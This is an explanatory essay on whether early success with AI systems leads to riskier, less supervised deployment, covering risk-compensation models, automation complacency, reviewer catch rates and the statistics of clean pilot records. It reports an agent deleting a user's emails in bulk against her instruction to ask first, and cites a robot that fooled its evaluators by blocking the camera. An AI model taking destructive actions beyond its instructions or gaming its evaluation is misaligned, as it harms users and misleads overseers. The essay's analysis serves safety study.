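# Does good early performance of AI systems lead to riskier deployment later?

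## What the claim says and how it could be tested

People who introduce an automated system usually start with a pilot, a limited deployment meant to show whether wider use makes sense. If the pilot goes well, they tend to give the system more work and more freedom, and to watch it less closely. Engineers and psychologists have asked for decades whether this makes the later deployment riskier than the pilot, and the same question now arises for AI agents.

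In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment work at Meta, gave the AI agent OpenClaw access to her main email inbox after it had handled a small test inbox well for weeks. She had told it to suggest deletions and wait for her approval, but the larger inbox overfilled the agent's working memory, and her instruction was lost when the software compressed the conversation to make room. The agent then deleted messages in bulk until she ran to the computer hosting it and stopped the process, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, which draws on her posts.

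The general claim is a chain of three links:

1. A good track record (the observed successes and failures of a system up to a given date) lowers the risk that people perceive.
2. Lower perceived risk leads them to widen the system's autonomy, meaning how much it may do without a person approving or watching each step, or its exposure, meaning how many tasks, miles or trades it carries out. They may also simply supervise it less.
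3. The wider deployment carries more risk than the narrow one did.

Yue's own explanation fits the start of the chain. She wrote that she "got overconfident" because the workflow had been succeeding. The rest of her case fits less well, because she did not knowingly give the agent more autonomy. She kept the instruction to ask first and had deleted the instructions to be proactive that she could find. She did change the exposure and the operating domain, meaning the conditions in which an owner lets a system work. The size of the real inbox caused the failure, so more weeks on the small one would probably not have revealed it.

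### Frontier agents and who sets their autonomy

Researchers have no agreed definition of an AI agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, defines one as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, add that an agent pursues goals with little or no human oversight, and they use "frontier AI" for particularly capable general-purpose AI. So a frontier agent is an agent built on one of the most capable general-purpose models. Such products are already in ordinary use, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 of the most widely deployed agents.

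*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from the agent's capability, and ranks it by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. A simple program that runs all day unwatched therefore has more autonomy than a very capable agent that must consult its user before every action. If this is right, improving a model does not by itself widen its deployment, because somebody has to decide to widen it.

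Either the user or the developer may reduce human review of an agent's actions. A user can switch on auto-approve, a setting that lets the agent act without asking for confirmation each time. In August 2026 the developer Anthropic changed the default in its coding agent, Claude Code, for most individual and team subscribers, so that an automated check, rather than the user, reviews each action.

### An accounting identity for harm

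Whether a wider deployment is riskier depends on several quantities that can move in opposite directions. The following identity keeps them apart:

expected harm per period = tasks × failure rate × share of failures not caught × severity

Severity is the harm one failure does if nobody stops it. The formula treats a caught failure as harmless. It also uses averages, so if the failures that supervisors miss tend to be the worst ones, severity has to be averaged over those failures only.

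Suppose a company pilots an AI system on 1,000 tasks and then expands to 50,000 with an improved version.

| | Pilot | After expansion | After expansion, supervision unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks per period | 1,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Failure rate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Share of failures not caught | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| Severity | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Expected harm per period | $1,000 | $50,000 | $10,000 |
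| Expected harm per task | $1.00 | $1.00 | $0.20 |

The pilot produces one failure per period on average, with a one-in-ten chance that nobody catches it. After the expansion, there are ten failures per period, and supervisors miss five of them. The system fails one-fifth as often per task, but supervisors miss five times as large a share of the failures, so harm per task is still $1. Total harm and the volume of useful work are both 50 times higher.

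The right-hand column isolates the effect of human behaviour. If supervision had stayed at the pilot's level, better reliability would have cut the harm per task to 20 cents, but reduced supervision cancelled all of that gain. Economists call riskier behaviour in response to a real or perceived gain in safety "risk compensation", and they try to predict its size with formal models. The offset is the share of the safety gain that this behaviour cancels. Here it is 100%. If it were above 100%, each task would be more dangerous than it was before the improvement.

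"Riskier" can therefore mean three things, and people who disagree about the claim are often using different meanings. If it means more harm per task, the expanded deployment is no riskier than the pilot. If it means more harm in total, the deployment is far riskier, though the same is true of almost any useful technology that spreads. It can also mean more harm than the benefits or the evidence justify, which matters most for a decision and is the hardest to measure.

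In the example, thinner supervision adds 80 cents of expected harm to each task, so dropping the closer review is worthwhile only if that review costs more than 80 cents a task. This calculation assumes that the party saving the money also bears the harm, which is often untrue, and that the company knows the new failure rate. In practice the company has to infer that rate from experience, and a pilot of 1,000 tasks is much too small to establish a rate of 1 in 5,000.

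Expansion can also raise severity, which the example holds constant. A wrongly deleted message in a test inbox does no harm. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures between people and agents, describes how, as agents gain autonomy, users get control back late, sometimes only after the agent has completed a consequential action, and wider effects make failures harder to reverse. In the identity, the share of failures not caught and their severity then both rise. Because the two are multiplied, moderate increases in both can outweigh a large improvement in reliability.

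The share of dangerous actions that supervisors miss can be high from the start. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session where one permission request had been replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, so about 86% got through. Their catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The share they missed therefore rose from 83% to 95%, which would increase expected harm by only about a seventh. A decline in vigilance increases expected harm most when supervision was good to begin with.

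The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers were not working on code they cared about, so the exact figures may not carry over to ordinary use. Still, the gap is wide enough to show that less human approval doesn't always mean less protection. A user who stops approving each action and relies on a good automated check may lower the share not caught, even though the AI has more autonomy in the ordinary sense.

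### Rival accounts

Several different processes could produce the sequence of good pilot, wider deployment and serious failure.

One is drift, in which people who have seen a system work reliably monitor it less well and may not notice the change. This is known as automation complacency. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) also argue that long use of agents wears down the skills that oversight requires. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", the idea that the more a system does, the less practice its operator gets at handling its failures. Their position paper collects evidence from many settings but does not measure how much harm follows.

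Organisations can also gradually come to accept warning signs because nothing bad has yet followed them, a process for which the sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalisation of deviance". In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, Willison (2025) endorses the security researcher Johann Rehberger's application of the idea to AI. Willison worries that few people will take a known weakness of agents seriously until it has caused a conspicuous loss.

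A more favourable reading is that people are right to check a system less as it improves, because checking it as closely as before would waste effort. Anthropic reports that between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on its own staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Sensible people would be expected to intervene less when their tool improves. The company also describes a "deployment overhang", in which agents could handle more autonomy than users give them. If this reading is right, total harm may well rise with use, but harm per task should not, and the benefits should rise at least as fast as total harm.

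People can find it hard to tell their own drift from rational updating. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular AI users, who described checking less when the stakes were low, when they were short of time or when the system had been doing well. Much of this was a deliberate trade-off. But one user said they might not realise they were being "mindless" when really busy, and several noticed a lapse only once an output was visibly wrong.

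The same researchers then gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect that the supplied tests did not detect. Participants left 43 of these defects unresolved, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. This is a problem for the favourable reading because people count a failure they don't notice as a success, so even someone who reasons perfectly from what they have seen will trust the system too much.

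Selection can make failure rates appear to rise after early success, even if nobody's behaviour changes. Suppose 100 companies each pilot the same system, which has a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, on 1,000 tasks. About 37 of them will see no failures, by luck. If only those companies expand, their systems will still fail at a rate of 1 in 1,000, but to an outsider it will look as though success made the companies careless.

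Competitive pressure makes a system's track record largely irrelevant to whether a firm expands its use. In *The AI Safety Paradox*, Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues (2026) reviewed 333 sources for Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British engineering-safety charity, and concluded that pressure to deploy untested technology quickly can displace both governance and assurance. A firm under that pressure would have expanded even after a mediocre pilot. Individuals feel similar pressure, and one user told Dissanayake and colleagues in an interview that people who do not use AI will fall behind those who do. *The AI Safety Paradox* does not estimate how much deployment competition causes, so it establishes only that the mechanism is plausible.

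Finally, people may err in the other direction. One visible failure can make them withdraw from a system that is still better than the alternative, in which case the usual problem after an early failure would be too little use. In the coding experiment, participants may have had a milder reaction, checking the agent's work more closely. They detected 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task on which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, and the detection rate before any visible failure was about the same as the overall rate after one. If the pattern holds up, though, the extra scrutiny after a visible failure fades quickly.

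### What would tell the accounts apart

The most direct way to separate drift from rational updating is to hold the real failure rate fixed, tell people what it is, and see whether they check less as successes accumulate. Someone who already knows the rate learns nothing about it from another success, and so has no reason to check less. If checking declines anyway, the cause is complacency, fatigue or boredom. Another test is to raise the stakes and see whether checking recovers. It should if people are weighing the effort of checking against its benefits.

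Usage data can help test the claim, but it usually fits more than one explanation. Anthropic found that new Claude Code users let it run with full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The increase could reflect complacency. But over a similar range of experience, users also went from interrupting the agent in 5% of turns to about 9%, which suggests that many had switched from approving actions in advance to intervening when needed. People for whom the tool worked badly had also presumably stopped using it long before their 750th session, so the experienced group would overrepresent people for whom it worked well.

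The timing of changes is more informative. If users were responding only to real improvement, autonomy should jump when a better model comes out. Anthropic observed that the longest stretches of uninterrupted work, the top 0.1%, grew smoothly across model releases, from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. Something besides the models evidently contributed to this growth, which could be growing trust, more ambitious projects, or improvements in the surrounding software.

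To detect selection, a researcher would have to follow every pilot, including those that were never expanded, and compare failure rates before and after expansion under the same supervision. To detect competitive pressure, they would check whether systems with poor pilots are expanded as readily as those with good ones, and whether expansion follows a rival's launch more closely than the system's own results. If people overreact to a failure, use would stay low afterward even where the system still outperforms what they use instead.

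In this claim, "systematically" means that the effect is a tendency across cases, including those in which nothing went wrong. It does not have to appear every time, but good track records must on average lead to wider or less supervised deployment than the same system would otherwise have had, and that deployment must be riskier in a stated sense. Striking incidents cannot establish this on their own. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Yue's post drew close to 10 million views, and her case is now listed publicly as *Incident 1542* (AI Incident Database, 2026). People who moved an agent from a test inbox to a real one and lost nothing had no reason to post about it, and nobody has counted them. More generally, Bengio and colleagues conclude that systematic data on the frequency and severity of AI-related harms remain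 limited for most risks.

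## What economic models of risk compensation predict

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that car safety rules had encouraged drivers to take more risks. The United States had begun to require seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns and padded instrument panels, as Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* recounts. Peltzman told Chicago Booth Review (2016) that seat belts encourage reckless driving because they make a crash less likely to injure the driver. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) trace the idea to a 1970 paper by Lave and Weber, which Peltzman developed more rigorously.

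Driving fast saves time but raises the risk of injury. A device that halves the injury from each crash makes driving fast less dangerous. By ordinary price theory, drivers will then tend to do more of it, just as people tend to buy more of a good when its price falls. If drivers respond by less than doubling their risk of crashing, they still end up safer. If they exactly double it, the offset is 100%, and if they more than double it, they end up less safe than before. Price theory predicts that drivers will take more risk, but not how much more.

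People outside the car are worse off whenever drivers take more risk, because seat belts don't protect them. Peltzman concluded from traffic data that extra deaths among people outside cars had cancelled the benefit to those inside. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) rejects both this conclusion and the theory behind it.

### One developer with a choice to make

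Philip Trammell, also an economist, has applied this reasoning to an AI developer. In his model the offset can exceed 100% even though the developer makes no mistake. The developer takes the system's safety, S, as given and chooses C, which stands for how capable the system is or how widely people use it. More capability makes a catastrophe likelier, and more safety makes it less likely:

probability of survival: P = exp(−C/S)

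The developer then maximises its expected value:

expected value = P × (C + k)

Here a catastrophe is worth 0, k is the value of life without the system, and each extra unit of C is worth 1 to the developer if no catastrophe happens. The best choice of C follows in three steps:

1. A small increase in C adds value at the rate P, because the extra capability is worth having only if the world survives.
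2. The same increase lowers the probability of survival at the rate P/S. Since a catastrophe would destroy everything the developer values, C + k, the cost is (C + k) × P/S.
3. The developer stops where the gain equals the cost. Setting P = (C + k) × P/S gives C = S − k. If S is less than k, the developer does not deploy at all.

Putting C = S − k into the first equation gives P = exp(−(1 − k/S)). If k is positive, meaning life without the system is better than a catastrophe, survival becomes less likely as safety improves.

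With k = 1, a system with S = 1 is too dangerous to use, so C is 0 and survival is certain. At S = 2 the developer chooses C = 1, and the probability of survival drops to about 0.61. At S = 10 it chooses C = 9, and the probability is about 0.41. Had C stayed at 1, raising S from 2 to 10 would have increased the probability to about 0.90, so the offset is roughly 167%. The developer knowingly gives up the extra safety for more capability, yet it is better off by its own standards because its expected value rises from 1.2 to 4.1.

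When safety S doubles, each extra unit of C does half as much damage to survival, so the developer increases C until C + k has doubled. If k is positive, C itself more than doubles. If k is 0, C exactly doubles and survival stays at about 0.37 whatever the level of safety.

These results do not require the exponential formula. With P = 1 − C²/S and k = 0, the probability of survival is always two-thirds, and with a positive k it again falls as S rises. The kind of safety work matters more. Trammell points out that making a modest system safer, without doing the same for a more ambitious one, gives the developer less reason to pursue the ambitious one.

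Now suppose that raising C above 9 brings no further benefit. The results stay the same up to S = 10. Beyond that, the developer gains nothing from more capability, so every improvement in safety raises the probability of survival. The relation between safety and survival is therefore U-shaped. The probability of survival returns to its S = 2 level of 0.61 only at S = 18, and it reaches about 0.91 at S = 100. Trammell considers the sharp turn at S = 10 unrealistic, since in practice people would probably always respond a little to extra safety.

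Commercial flying is on the rising side of the curve. If aircraft still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes did, hardly anyone would fly and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. Once flying was safe enough for wide use, recklessness could gain airlines little more than slightly cheaper tickets and a few minutes saved, so further safety work made each flight safer. In motor racing, by contrast, driving slightly faster can noticeably improve the chance of winning. If fear of a crash holds drivers back, they will respond to any safety improvement by driving faster, which will cancel much of its benefit.

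The equations suit failures that wipe out everything a deployment has gained, such as a fatal crash or a bankruptcy. They suit an email agent less well, because its user keeps the benefit of the messages it handled properly before it failed.

### What a good track record changes

Safety work raises S, while a track record changes the developer's beliefs about S and may not change S itself. A pilot can lead to improvements when engineers fix the failures it reveals, but a flawless pilot reveals no failures to fix.

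Trammell's model can account for mistaken beliefs, because the developer chooses C based on the level of safety it believes it has, while survival depends on the actual level. The table again uses k = 1 and shows two developers before and after a successful pilot that convinces both that S is 4.

| | Actual S | Believed S | Chosen C | Actual survival | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A before the pilot | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1.21 |
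| Developer A after the pilot | 2 | 4 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.89 |
| Developer B before the pilot | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.78 | 1.56 |
| Developer B after the pilot | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 1.89 |

The pilot misleads developer A, which expands too far. Its expected value falls to 0.89, less than the 1.00 it would have had if it had never deployed the system. Developer B was too cautious, and the pilot corrects its belief. Both developers expand use because the pilot succeeded, and survival becomes less likely in both cases. An observer would therefore need to know the actual level of safety to tell which developer had made a mistake.

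*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes several ways in which developers could end up like developer A. In one example, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed its gripper between the object and the camera, so the people judging it thought it had succeeded. The paper also warns that a method may make today's systems safe but not work on more capable ones, in which case people can learn little about the more capable systems from a good record with today's.

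### Whether anyone is holding back

A critic replied to Trammell that risk compensation happens only if developers are holding back. If they are already pushing C as far as is useful, more safety won't lead them to push it further, so it is simply good. The critic doubted that fear of accidents was holding developers back much at the time and thought it might never do so.

Trammell largely agreed about the present. Existing systems were neither very capable nor very dangerous, so safety concerns were not limiting them much. He expected that to change once developers could build systems with enormous benefits and large risks, because they would then have reason to stop well short of what was technically possible. Safety improvements could then lead developers to relax much of that restraint.

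Calls for restraint have since become common. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in September 2026 for slowing the development of AI capabilities, and that the heads of several rival companies soon voiced support. But *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments that six companies signed the same month, does not limit how fast they develop AI.

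Trammell's condition is easier to see among people who use AI agents. If Anthropic is right about a "deployment overhang", these users are holding back, so they have some caution they could relax after a good record. This does not settle whether relaxing it would be a mistake.

### When other people bear the harm

In Trammell's model, the developer suffers all the harm from a catastrophe. Developers often suffer only part of it, and Guest and colleagues describe how this creates a "dangerous valley". A developer won't release a very unsafe system because doing so would hurt the developer too, and a very safe system does little damage. Between these extremes, a system can be safe enough for the developer to profit from releasing it but too dangerous for society to benefit.

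Suppose a release is worth $10 million to the developer, and a failure would cost the developer $20 million and everyone else $100 million. The developer gains on average if the probability of failure is below 50%, but society as a whole gains only if the probability is below about 8%. Safety work that cuts the probability from 60% to 30% would therefore lead the developer to release the system, which on average would earn the developer $4 million and cost everyone else $30 million. If the work had cut the probability to 5%, both the developer and society would have gained on average.

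Guest and colleagues assume that the developer has a reasonably accurate view of the risk, but add that it could also enter the valley without realising it. This could happen if a pilot that succeeded by luck made a failure probability of 60% look like 30%. The developer would then lose money on average as well.

### Rivals

Competition gives AI developers a reason to trade safety improvements for performance. The research group Modeling Cooperation has published an interactive version of a model by Robert Trager, Nicholas Emery-Xu and three co-authors in which companies trade safety against performance. A safety breakthrough lets each company offer the same performance at lower risk, but companies may instead build riskier systems to beat their competitors, which can cancel the entire safety gain. In one of the group's examples, small improvements leave overall safety unchanged, while larger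 ones increase it once companies reach a level of performance that they can hardly afford to exceed. The group considers it highly unlikely in practice that a safety improvement would raise total risk, because in the model this happens only under restrictive assumptions about how the improvement works and how the winner emerges. Trammell also expects compensation to be partial in most cases.

A company's position in the race also affects how much risk it takes. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models competition between states and finds that a country trailing far behind will usually wait, while one close behind a bitter rival will cut corners on safety to catch up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some support from a laboratory experiment, in which participants who were behind were more inclined to choose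 the unsafe option. Players also responded to what their opponent had just done. People can therefore take more risk without believing that the risk has fallen, though an idealised game is weak evidence about how companies behave.

A public track record also gives rivals information about a company's capability. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) finds that learning a rival's capability can raise or lower risk. States compete less when they discover they are far apart in capability, but sacrifice much more safety to win when they discover they are close. Similarly, one company's successful deployment could lead a close competitor to hurry, even if the successful company doesn't change its own behavior.

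Low risk can make it harder for competing firms to hold back. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh, a firm keeps developing regardless of what its rival does when the danger is small relative to the profit. When the danger is large, it prefers to stop if its rival also stops. Evidence that a technology is less dangerous than feared could therefore lead two firms to race when they would otherwise have held back.

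In their later model, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a safety threshold rises at a constant rate, and firms face no risk of disaster while their capabilities stay below it. A lower risk above the threshold still favours racing, but a faster-rising threshold favours restraint, because firms can then expand faster while staying below it. A good record may thus give firms more reason to race if they infer that exceeding the threshold isn't very dangerous, but more reason to stay below it if they infer that safety research is raising the threshold quickly.

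### Failures that spread

Most of these models treat risk as a single quantity. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, separate the chance that a system fails from the chance that the failure does harm:

expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

This applies the earlier identity for harm to a single task. P(F) is the failure rate. P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure leads to harm at automation level A, and it replaces the share of failures not caught. Here S stands for severity, not safety as in Trammell.

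The framework also predicts a form of risk compensation. Human review costs money, and it prevents less harm when the system is less likely to fail. A company that minimises its total costs will therefore automate more as the system becomes more reliable.

How much of the safety gain remains depends on how well review works. In the earlier example, supervisors went from missing 10% of failures to missing 50%, which cancelled the whole gain in reliability. A company that bore all the harm itself would choose those miss rates if every extra 69 cents of review per task halved the share of failures missed. Compared with keeping review at its earlier level, it would save $1.61 per task on review and add 80 cents of expected harm.

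Now suppose halving the share missed requires doubling the review budget. Starting from the same 10%, the company would let the share rise to only about 22%. Expected harm would fall from $1 to 45 cents a task, and the offset would be 31%. Reliability improves by the same amount in both cases, and neither company is complacent.

In a worked example by Srivastava and Sah, a lender adds human review to an automated approval system and cuts its expected loss from $1,275 to $225 per decision. They invented the inputs, including the assumption that reviewers catch 85% of failures. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped only about 14% of dangerous commands, so a company should measure how many failures its own reviewers catch before relying on a similar saving.

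They also assume that the level of automation does not affect how often the system fails, but acknowledge that this could be wrong, for instance because a highly automated system handles more cases, including more unusual ones. Good track records also make the framework harder to test. If companies automate their most reliable systems first, highly automated systems will tend to have fewer failures to begin with, and a simple comparison of harm rates will make automation look safer than it is.

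### Why the models cannot give the size of the effect

The numbers in even the most detailed of these models come from assumptions. Gan calculates that three competing AI laboratories would pass through a dangerous period of development in 18 months, but would take 69 months under a common rule on research. The 18-month figure comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan sets the strength of competition so that the model reproduces an assumed level of research spending. Removing competition as the first step eliminates over 90% of the extra risk from racing if the assumed chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, and 69% of it if that chance is 25%. Gan presents these results as an illustration.

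To predict the effect of a good track record, we would still need to know how much a success changes people's beliefs and how much they then expand use or cut back supervision. Srivastava and Sah leave the effect of automation on harm to future measurement, including whether harm rises steadily with automation or jumps at some threshold. Trammell adds that early measurements may be misleading because people need time to notice that something has become safer and then change their habits. A study that ends soon after an improvement may therefore record most of the benefit and little of the compensation.

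## What a clean record can show about rare failures

Statistical methods can show how much a success should change people's beliefs, which the economic models do not specify. The simplest case is a pilot with no failures.

Suppose a system fails with the same probability p on every task, and one task has no influence on the next. The probability of n tasks without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5% and solve for p:

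(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember it when they read about an operation with no reported complications, or when they had not yet had a disaster themselves (*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*).

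After 1,000 clean tasks, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. A system at that bound would fail about 300 times in the next 100,000 tasks. The table shows how often systems of different quality would complete the same pilot without a failure.

| True failure rate | Chance of a clean pilot of 1,000 tasks | Expected failures in the next 100,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 1,000 |
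| 3 in 1,000 | 5% | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 100 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 61% | 50 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 10 |

A system that fails once in 2,000 tasks will therefore pass more often than not, and then fail about 50 times after the expansion. A company would need 15,000 tasks without a failure to lower the bound to 1 in 5,000, the rate assumed for the improved system in the first worked example.

The 95% in the rule means that a system with a failure rate above 0.3% would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the failure rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.3%. The bound isn't a best estimate either. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulators of medicines require the rule, even though it can overstate the frequency of a side effect that nobody saw in the trials. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator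 Problems* argues that a decision-maker should be candid rather than conservative and use everything known about the system, because cautious bounds can backfire in later calculations.

### When failures must be extremely rare

Aviation rules have long required that catastrophic failures occur less than once in a billion flight hours. In 1993, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. One copy running continuously would take about 1.1 million years, on average, to fail once. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce that to 114 years, but a single failure is too few for a good estimate of the failure rate.

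Even if engineers fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement, testing can still take far too long. Butler and Finelli tried this method with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98% after the first repair to under 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years to appear.

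Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that progress slows because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. They describe a command and control system that developers repaired after each failure. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total running time grew almost twelvefold, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

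They also derive a rule for an observer who begins with no opinion about the failure rate. After a period t₀ without failure, the probability of a further period t without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t), so the chance of lasting as long again is one half. For the pilot, this gives a 50% chance that the next 1,000 tasks will also be clean, but only about a 1% chance that the next 100,000 will be.

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report on self-driving cars by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND. It starts from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars are at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the cars did cause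 deaths at the human rate, estimating that rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor to a system-safety mailing list asked why the fleet should have only 100 cars. With 100,000 cars each driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, the time needed would fall from 400 years to 14. The arithmetic is right, but the developer would first have to put 100,000 cars on public roads. When failures are very rare, developers can't collect much of the evidence that would justify a wide deployment until they have already deployed widely.

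Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisit their earlier argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and stress that they never proposed a fixed limit on what engineers can demonstrate. Faster computers had already made very long simulated tests practical. With such tests, the main doubts become whether the simulation is realistic and whether the software that checks the results can be trusted.

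### How much prior evidence helps

Most developers have some evidence about a system's reliability before it builds up a record. They may have checked the design, run simulations or added a simple back-up whose correctness they can verify. Bayesian statistics combines such evidence with the record, but normally requires a full probability distribution for the failure rate, which hardly anyone can justify. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a statement the assessor can defend, such as 90% confidence that the system meets its engineering goal. It then finds the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with that statement and the record.

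Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) applied this to the RAND problem in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. The engineering goal is a car 100 times safer than human drivers, but they only need to show that the car is at least as safe as human drivers.

| Confidence before road testing that the goal has been met | Fatality-free miles needed | The same calculation for a claim of 1 failure in 5,000 tasks |
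|---|---|---|
| 90% | 69 million | about 3,800 clean tasks |
| 10% | 476 million | about 26,000 clean tasks |
| Not used (classical method) | 275 million | about 15,000 clean tasks |

In the pessimistic case, the car either just meets its goal or is just worse than a human driver. In the favourable case, most of the confidence is there before the road test begins. Confidence of 90% is odds of 9 to 1, and 95% is odds of 19 to 1, so the test only has to roughly double the odds to raise confidence from 90% to 95%. Someone who starts at 10% needs a test that multiplies the odds by 171 to reach 95%.

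That prior confidence needs a source, such as the track record of the development method. Littlewood and Strigini consider a method that has succeeded in all n of its previous projects. For someone with no other information, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so a prior of 90% requires eight successes in a row on comparable projects. They doubt that many software methods have such a record. The conservative method also becomes much stricter when failures occur. In one example with 43 deaths, it requires 79 billion miles, compared with 5 billion for the classical method.

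When deciding whether to expand a system's use, it is more useful to know how much further operation a clean record can support. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) shows that this amount is a multiple of past operation. If an assessor is 90% sure beforehand that the system has no dangerous design fault, a clean record supports roughly 95% confidence in about five times as much further operation without a mishap, so 1,000 clean tasks support about 5,000 more. To be 95% confident about 100 times as much operation as in the record, the assessor must have been about 95% sure at the start, so the record adds almost nothing to the assessor's confidence.

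A growing deployment also uses up that allowance faster. If a fleet adds the same number of systems each year, it will complete a further five times its past operation in only about 1.45 times as long as it has already been running.

### Why the deployment can be worse than the pilot

All these calculations assume that later tasks resemble the earlier ones. Companies often pilot a system on easier work, much as Summer Yue tried her email agent on a small inbox. Suppose 2% of tasks in full deployment are unusual, and the system fails on 1 in 50 of those but only 1 in 10,000 ordinary tasks. Its overall failure rate would be about 1 in 2,000. A pilot of 1,000 tasks would have a 61% chance of showing no failures if it used the full mix of tasks, and a 90% chance if it used only ordinary ones. After expansion, four-fifths of the failures would come from the unusual tasks that the second pilot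 left out.

Repetition causes a milder form of the same problem, since a company learns less from 1,000 nearly identical tasks than from 1,000 varied ones. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that if an assessor doubts that test results are independent, a very long clean record can reduce confidence that the failure rate is below a given bound. This does not apply if the system may have no faults at all.

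Supervision is also usually closer during a pilot. Kalra and Paddock note that developers nearly always test autonomous cars with trained drivers ready to take over. If a company counts only the failures that its supervisors missed, the record reflects both the system's reliability and the supervisors' ability to catch failures. Suppose the system fails once in 200 tasks and supervisors catch 90% of failures. Uncaught failures then occur once in 2,000 tasks, so the pilot again has a 61% chance of showing no failures. If supervisors catch only half of failures after the expansion, they will miss 250 in 100,000 tasks, compared with 50 at the pilot's catch rate.

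Counting every intervention as a failure would avoid this error but could make the system look worse than it is. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, point out that a safe outcome after a car brakes does not show that braking was necessary. Engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened if the car had not braked. Closer supervision can also increase the number of recorded failures, because people notice errors they would otherwise miss. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* therefore advises anyone who reads "no serious adverse effects" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them.

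Expanding only the systems with clean pilots can make failure rates appear to rise, even when conditions and supervision stay the same. Suppose companies pilot 100 systems on 1,000 tasks each. Half of the systems fail once in 10,000 tasks and half fail once in 500. About 45 of the good systems and 7 of the bad ones will have clean pilots. If companies expand only those 52, the expanded systems will fail about 35 times per 100,000 tasks on average, compared with 105 for all 100 systems. The seven bad systems will cause about three-quarters of those failures. The pilots screen out most of the bad systems, but the remaining systems' clean records are partly luck. Their failure rates will therefore appear to rise through regression to the mean, as in the earlier example of 100 companies with identical systems.

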